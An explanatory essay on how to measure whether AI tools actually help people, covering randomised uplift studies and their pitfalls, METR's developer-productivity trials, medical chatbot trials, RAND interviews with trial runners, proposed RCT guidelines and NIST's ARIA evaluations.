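Even if the chatbot company's raters are real people who resemble the patients and read carefully, the company learns only which answers patients prefer, not whether patients who use the chatbot make better decisions about their health. A patient can like an answer and still misread or ignore it. She may also get a poor answer because she left out an important symptom.

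To find out what the chatbot does for patients, the company has to compare people who have it with people who don't. Researchers call this kind of experiment an *uplift study*, although access to AI can also make people perform worse. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* describes a playbook that separates the questions of whether a tool works as intended, whether people engage with it and whether it improves outcomes. Ratings can help answer the first two questions, but they are weak evidence about outcomes.

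### An uplift study of the health chatbot

The company first chooses which population to recruit from. If its claim is about a health service's patients, it should recruit patients, including some who have hardly ever used a chatbot.

The study then randomly assigns 600 volunteers, 300 to the chatbot and 300 to a comparison group. Patients who choose to use a chatbot are probably younger and more confident than those who don't, and might make better decisions even without it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in these ways, apart from chance differences.

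The comparison condition determines what the result means. If the comparison group is not allowed to look anything up, the chatbot will probably seem useful, but few people with a worrying symptom look up nothing. A more realistic comparison lets participants do what they normally would, such as search the web or phone a nurse. If many of them would normally ask another chatbot, the study measures what the company's chatbot adds to the one they already have.

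Next, the company chooses an outcome and writes it down before collecting any data. Each participant could read a description of an illness and decide whether to treat it at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. Doctors would agree on the right decision beforehand. The company can also ask participants how satisfied they were, as long as it reports satisfaction separately.

Suppose 180 of the 300 people with the chatbot (60%) decide correctly, compared with 165 of the 300 (55%) in the other group. The uplift is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the chatbot could be anything from slightly harmful to very useful. The analysis should keep everyone in the group the company assigned them to, even patients who never opened the chatbot. If the company dropped those patients, it would compare only the patients keen enough to open the chatbot with everyone in the other group.

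### METR's trials with software developers

People can misjudge how AI affects their work. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced open-source developers as they completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%, as restated in METR 2026).

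The 19% figure applies only to early-2025 tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR started in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

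METR doesn't trust the new estimates, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

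Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. Over all ten, AI cuts her time from 80 hours to 40, or by 50%. If she submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the study will find a saving of 10%. Even flawless random assignment can't correct this, because it covers only the tasks she submits.

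Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Some developers wrote better code or more documentation in one condition than in the other, so tasks that took the same time could involve different amounts of work. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

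METR considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to take part. Researchers can also study how people work without telling them whether to use AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to explore an upper limit on their productivity gains.

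METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make the same piece of AI training software run faster, and each had eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

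Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from withholding tasks they would hate to do by hand, and counting only active time avoids the problem of time spent waiting for agents. But the 1.8 is one model's advantage over another, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. The gain also comes from a single optimisation task and may not be typical of other tasks.

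### Faster at what?

Even a well-run trial can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. Writing twice as much code doesn't necessarily produce twice as much useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but their releases of new software didn't increase as much.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely reason in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, developers became more productive at coding, but colleagues took longer to review the code, commented more and sent a larger share of it back for revision. The gains therefore only partly reached the finished software. The study compared companies that adopted AI at different times, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because early adopters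 may have been changing in other ways. But a trial that timed individual developers could easily have missed the extra work for their reviewers.

The volume of code produced can exaggerate AI's benefit even when the benefit is large. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In another of the notes, METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A gain of that size is far larger than any in METR's trials but well short of eightfold.

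### Good answers that don't help the user

The medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), is closer to the chatbot company's problem. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult a different language model, and the fourth used whatever its members would normally use at home.

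When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do and worse at identifying conditions. Participants often left out important details, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer.

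Raters who read the models' answers to the full descriptions would probably have scored them highly, and rightly so. But the models were answering complete, carefully written questions, whereas a real user has to decide which symptoms to mention. The chatbot company has the same problem if it collects tidy questions, saves the answers and asks 200 people to compare them.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in the spring of 2024, so the 35% may no longer hold. The explanation is less likely to be out of date, because the models already recognised nearly all the conditions when given the facts. To close the gap, a newer model would need more than better medical knowledge. It would have to ask users better questions and make the important part of its reply harder to miss. Current models may well do this, but only a new trial with users can show whether they do. The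 participants also weren't ill, and somebody in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to read carefully.

Another study, with trained users, had more encouraging results. In 2025, Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, reported on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. They randomly gave some clinicians a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly, but most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit could easily be too small to detect in that outcome. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the better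 result, but one is that the AI in the Kenyan clinics didn't depend on a patient knowing what to type.

### Why AI is hard to test like a drug

Unlike a drug, a chatbot can change during a trial, and people who aren't given it can often get it elsewhere. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led by researchers at the research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants and covered subjects from software to medicine. Seven of the 16 looked at whether AI could help people cause serious harm.

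The difficulty most specific to AI is that a model can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that supposedly the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. The team could no longer access the earlier version.

Suppose the company's chatbot raises the share of correct decisions by 4 percentage points in June and by 12 after an update in July. A study with equal numbers of participants in each month will show an average gain of 8 points, which is not the effect of either version. That is still a fair average for the period if the company tests the chatbot group and the comparison group side by side throughout. The result is harder to interpret if some participants have the old version while others have the new one. The interviewees wanted developers to keep a fixed version available for the length of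 a study. The chatbot company can do this easily if it runs its own model, but an outside researcher depends on the developer.

Comparison groups can also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In the simplest case, where AI helps everyone equally, the measured effect is

(share using AI in the AI group − share using it in the comparison group) × true effect

If 80% of the chatbot group use the chatbot, 30% of the comparison group secretly use an equally good one, and the true effect is 10 points, the study will measure an effect of only 5. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, or offering an "amnesty" at the end for participants who admit to cheating. They also suggested removing the data of those who broke the rules. This can create a new bias, because the people who cheat may be those who found the task hardest,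 and removing them would make the comparison group look more capable than it was. The company should first report the result for everyone, then the result without the cheaters as a secondary analysis.

Barring the comparison group from using AI is becoming less realistic, because web search, word processors and programming tools now include it and many people no longer work without it. Paskov and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly what technology the comparison group had. The same AI system may give an uplift of 10 points over web search and none over last year's free chatbot.

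Participants' skill with chatbots is also changing. An interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete beginner would get little from a chatbot but might do much better after six months of practice. This makes it risky to compare a study from 2024 with one from 2026, since the people have changed as well as the models. Researchers can train all participants before the study, or measure their experience and balance it across groups. But training makes the results less relevant to untrained users. Another interviewee pointed out that people who decide whether to release a model often want to know what users will be able to do with it in a few years, which no study of today's users can measure directly.

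People know when they are talking to a chatbot, so a study can't hide which group they are in, as drug trials often do with a placebo. Participants who expect the chatbot to help may try harder or stop thinking for themselves. A company that wants to know what will happen after launch may not need to remove the effect of these expectations, because real users will have them too. Researchers can still keep the people who mark the results from knowing which participants had AI.

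Studies of misuse have further limits. Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ. They also have to choose one route to the harm, and one interviewee warned that AI might give an advantage on another route even if it gives none on the one tested. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published because of security or commercial secrecy. Another interviewee complained that developers' published summaries often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

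Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts, but only one of the 16 who agreed to an interview worked for an AI company, so the report contains little about how developers run these studies internally. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. More people have come to rely on AI since then, which has probably made it harder to find a comparison group willing to go without it.

### Thirty-three guidelines

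In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) try to turn such lessons into a standard. Part of the problem is that organisations define "uplift" differently. RAND has used it to mean any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute to mean help for people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI to mean the improvement of one model over another. Kelly and colleagues define their subject as randomised trials that measure the effect of AI access or use on a given outcome.

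They derive 33 guidelines from five principles. The outcome should measure the ability in question rather than something AI makes easy to produce, such as fluent text. The difference between the groups should be due to the AI. Researchers should state which people, tasks and settings the result applies to, and have enough data to support the claim. Finally, outsiders should be able to check the work. The health chatbot study would fail the first principle if it scored how well patients wrote about their symptoms, since a chatbot could improve the writing without improving the patient's understanding.

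For a new claim about cause and effect, Kelly and colleagues want a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants for the same power. The stricter threshold is sensible for a company that wants to advertise a benefit. It is less suitable for a study of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, where missing a real effect could be worse than raising a false alarm. If such a study doesn't reach 0.005, it would be a mistake to treat that as evidence that the model is safe. Kelly and colleagues also ask for effect sizes with confidence intervals, which would help readers avoid that mistake.

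The proposed transparency ladder has four levels. The first requires researchers to disclose which open-science practices they followed, the second requires them to share their materials and data, and the third requires an independent party to verify them. The fourth covers whether others get the same result from the same data, from a different analysis or from new participants. Because each of the first three levels builds on the one before, a study that keeps its materials and data secret can't get past the first, even if an outside auditor has checked everything. A separate route for confidential audits would be useful for research on dangerous abilities.

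### How NIST runs its own evaluations

NIST has run its own evaluations with people through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in a report from November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder.

Each scenario had three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming, and field testing. In model testing, testers checked whether an application could do what its developer claimed. In field testing, people used the application much as they would in ordinary life, in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". NIST's evaluation plan says it added field testing because existing tests don't adequately consider how people act on what an AI system tells them.

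In ARIA, testers fill in a questionnaire about their experience of a conversation, and trained assessors read and annotate the same dialogue. This helps guard against convincing errors. A tester may be delighted with a meal plan that contains something she said she was allergic to, but an assessor who reads the whole exchange may notice the mistake.

NIST combines the evidence in a *measurement tree*, which has individual answers at the bottom and broad qualities such as safety at the top. NIST's slides for participating teams give an invented example for bias, where a higher score means more risk. In field testing, the users' answers average 0.375 and the assessors' 0.533, and the average of those two figures is 0.454. Red teaming scores 0.838. The overall bias score is the higher of the two results, 0.838, whereas averaging them would have given about 0.65. Taking the maximum is more cautious,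 because good behavior in ordinary use then can't offset failures under attack. Averaging users and assessors is riskier, since it can hide disagreement between them, which NIST collected both sets of answers to find. NIST treats the whole tree as the score so that readers can examine the lower levels, but many will probably look only at the top.

In the pilot report, NIST concludes that its three kinds of testing can produce both assessors' judgements and testers' perceptions, and that the trees are a transparent way to combine them. This shows that the procedure is workable, but seven applications are too few to show whether a bad score predicts harm in real use.

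ARIA also isn't an uplift study, because none of its three levels includes people who do the same task without the application. NIST hopes that field tests will show whether, how often and for whom an interaction "contributed to a positive or negative impact". But if half the users of a meal planner end up with a healthy plan, NIST can't tell how many would have made one with a cookery book. Adding a comparison group to field testing would fix this, but NIST would have to recruit more people.

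NIST holds itself to a clearer standard for protecting participants than the one it sets for others in MEASURE 2.2. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, all tests with users follow standard human-subject protocols, and NIST's Research Protections Office must approve them before anyone enrols.

On November 24, 2026, NIST released the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift studies need more detail on both halves of MEASURE 2.2 than NIST gave in 2023. The relevant population has to be defined partly by skill with AI, because the same model may help an expert user and confuse a beginner. People in the comparison group are also human subjects, and they should know before they agree to take part if the study will ask them to go without a tool they rely on at work or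 for health advice.

### When ratings are the right tool

An uplift study is the right choice when the claim is about an effect on people, such as "patients make better decisions with our chatbot" or "developers finish sooner". It is a poor choice for a claim about the output itself. Whether a reply is rude, confusing or demeaning to people with dementia depends on how people perceive it, so researchers have to ask them. Patients might make equally good decisions with a polite chatbot and an insulting one, so an uplift study could miss a difference the company would want to know about.

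Some results also need a person to judge their quality. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming problems that uses software tests to check whether an AI agent's solution works. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the passing solutions by recent agents. The tests objectively measured what the code did, but they missed qualities that experienced programmers could see.

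Measuring what people do can take longer than asking them, and it can put them at risk. The company can show saved answers to new raters within days, whereas each uplift study needs new participants, and the model may be out of date by the time the study ends. If a pharmacist can see that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, the company should correct it at once. It would be unethical to give that answer to 300 patients to find out how many follow it.

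For most products, a company should first use experts to remove dangerous answers, then ratings to choose between the remaining versions, and finally an uplift study to test the one it intends to release. It could save money on the uplift study if it has to introduce the chatbot gradually anyway. An interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues suggested using such staggered launches as experiments. If the health service can offer the chatbot to only half its clinics in the first three months, it can choose those clinics at random, tell patients about the study, and compare how many patients in each half get the right care.
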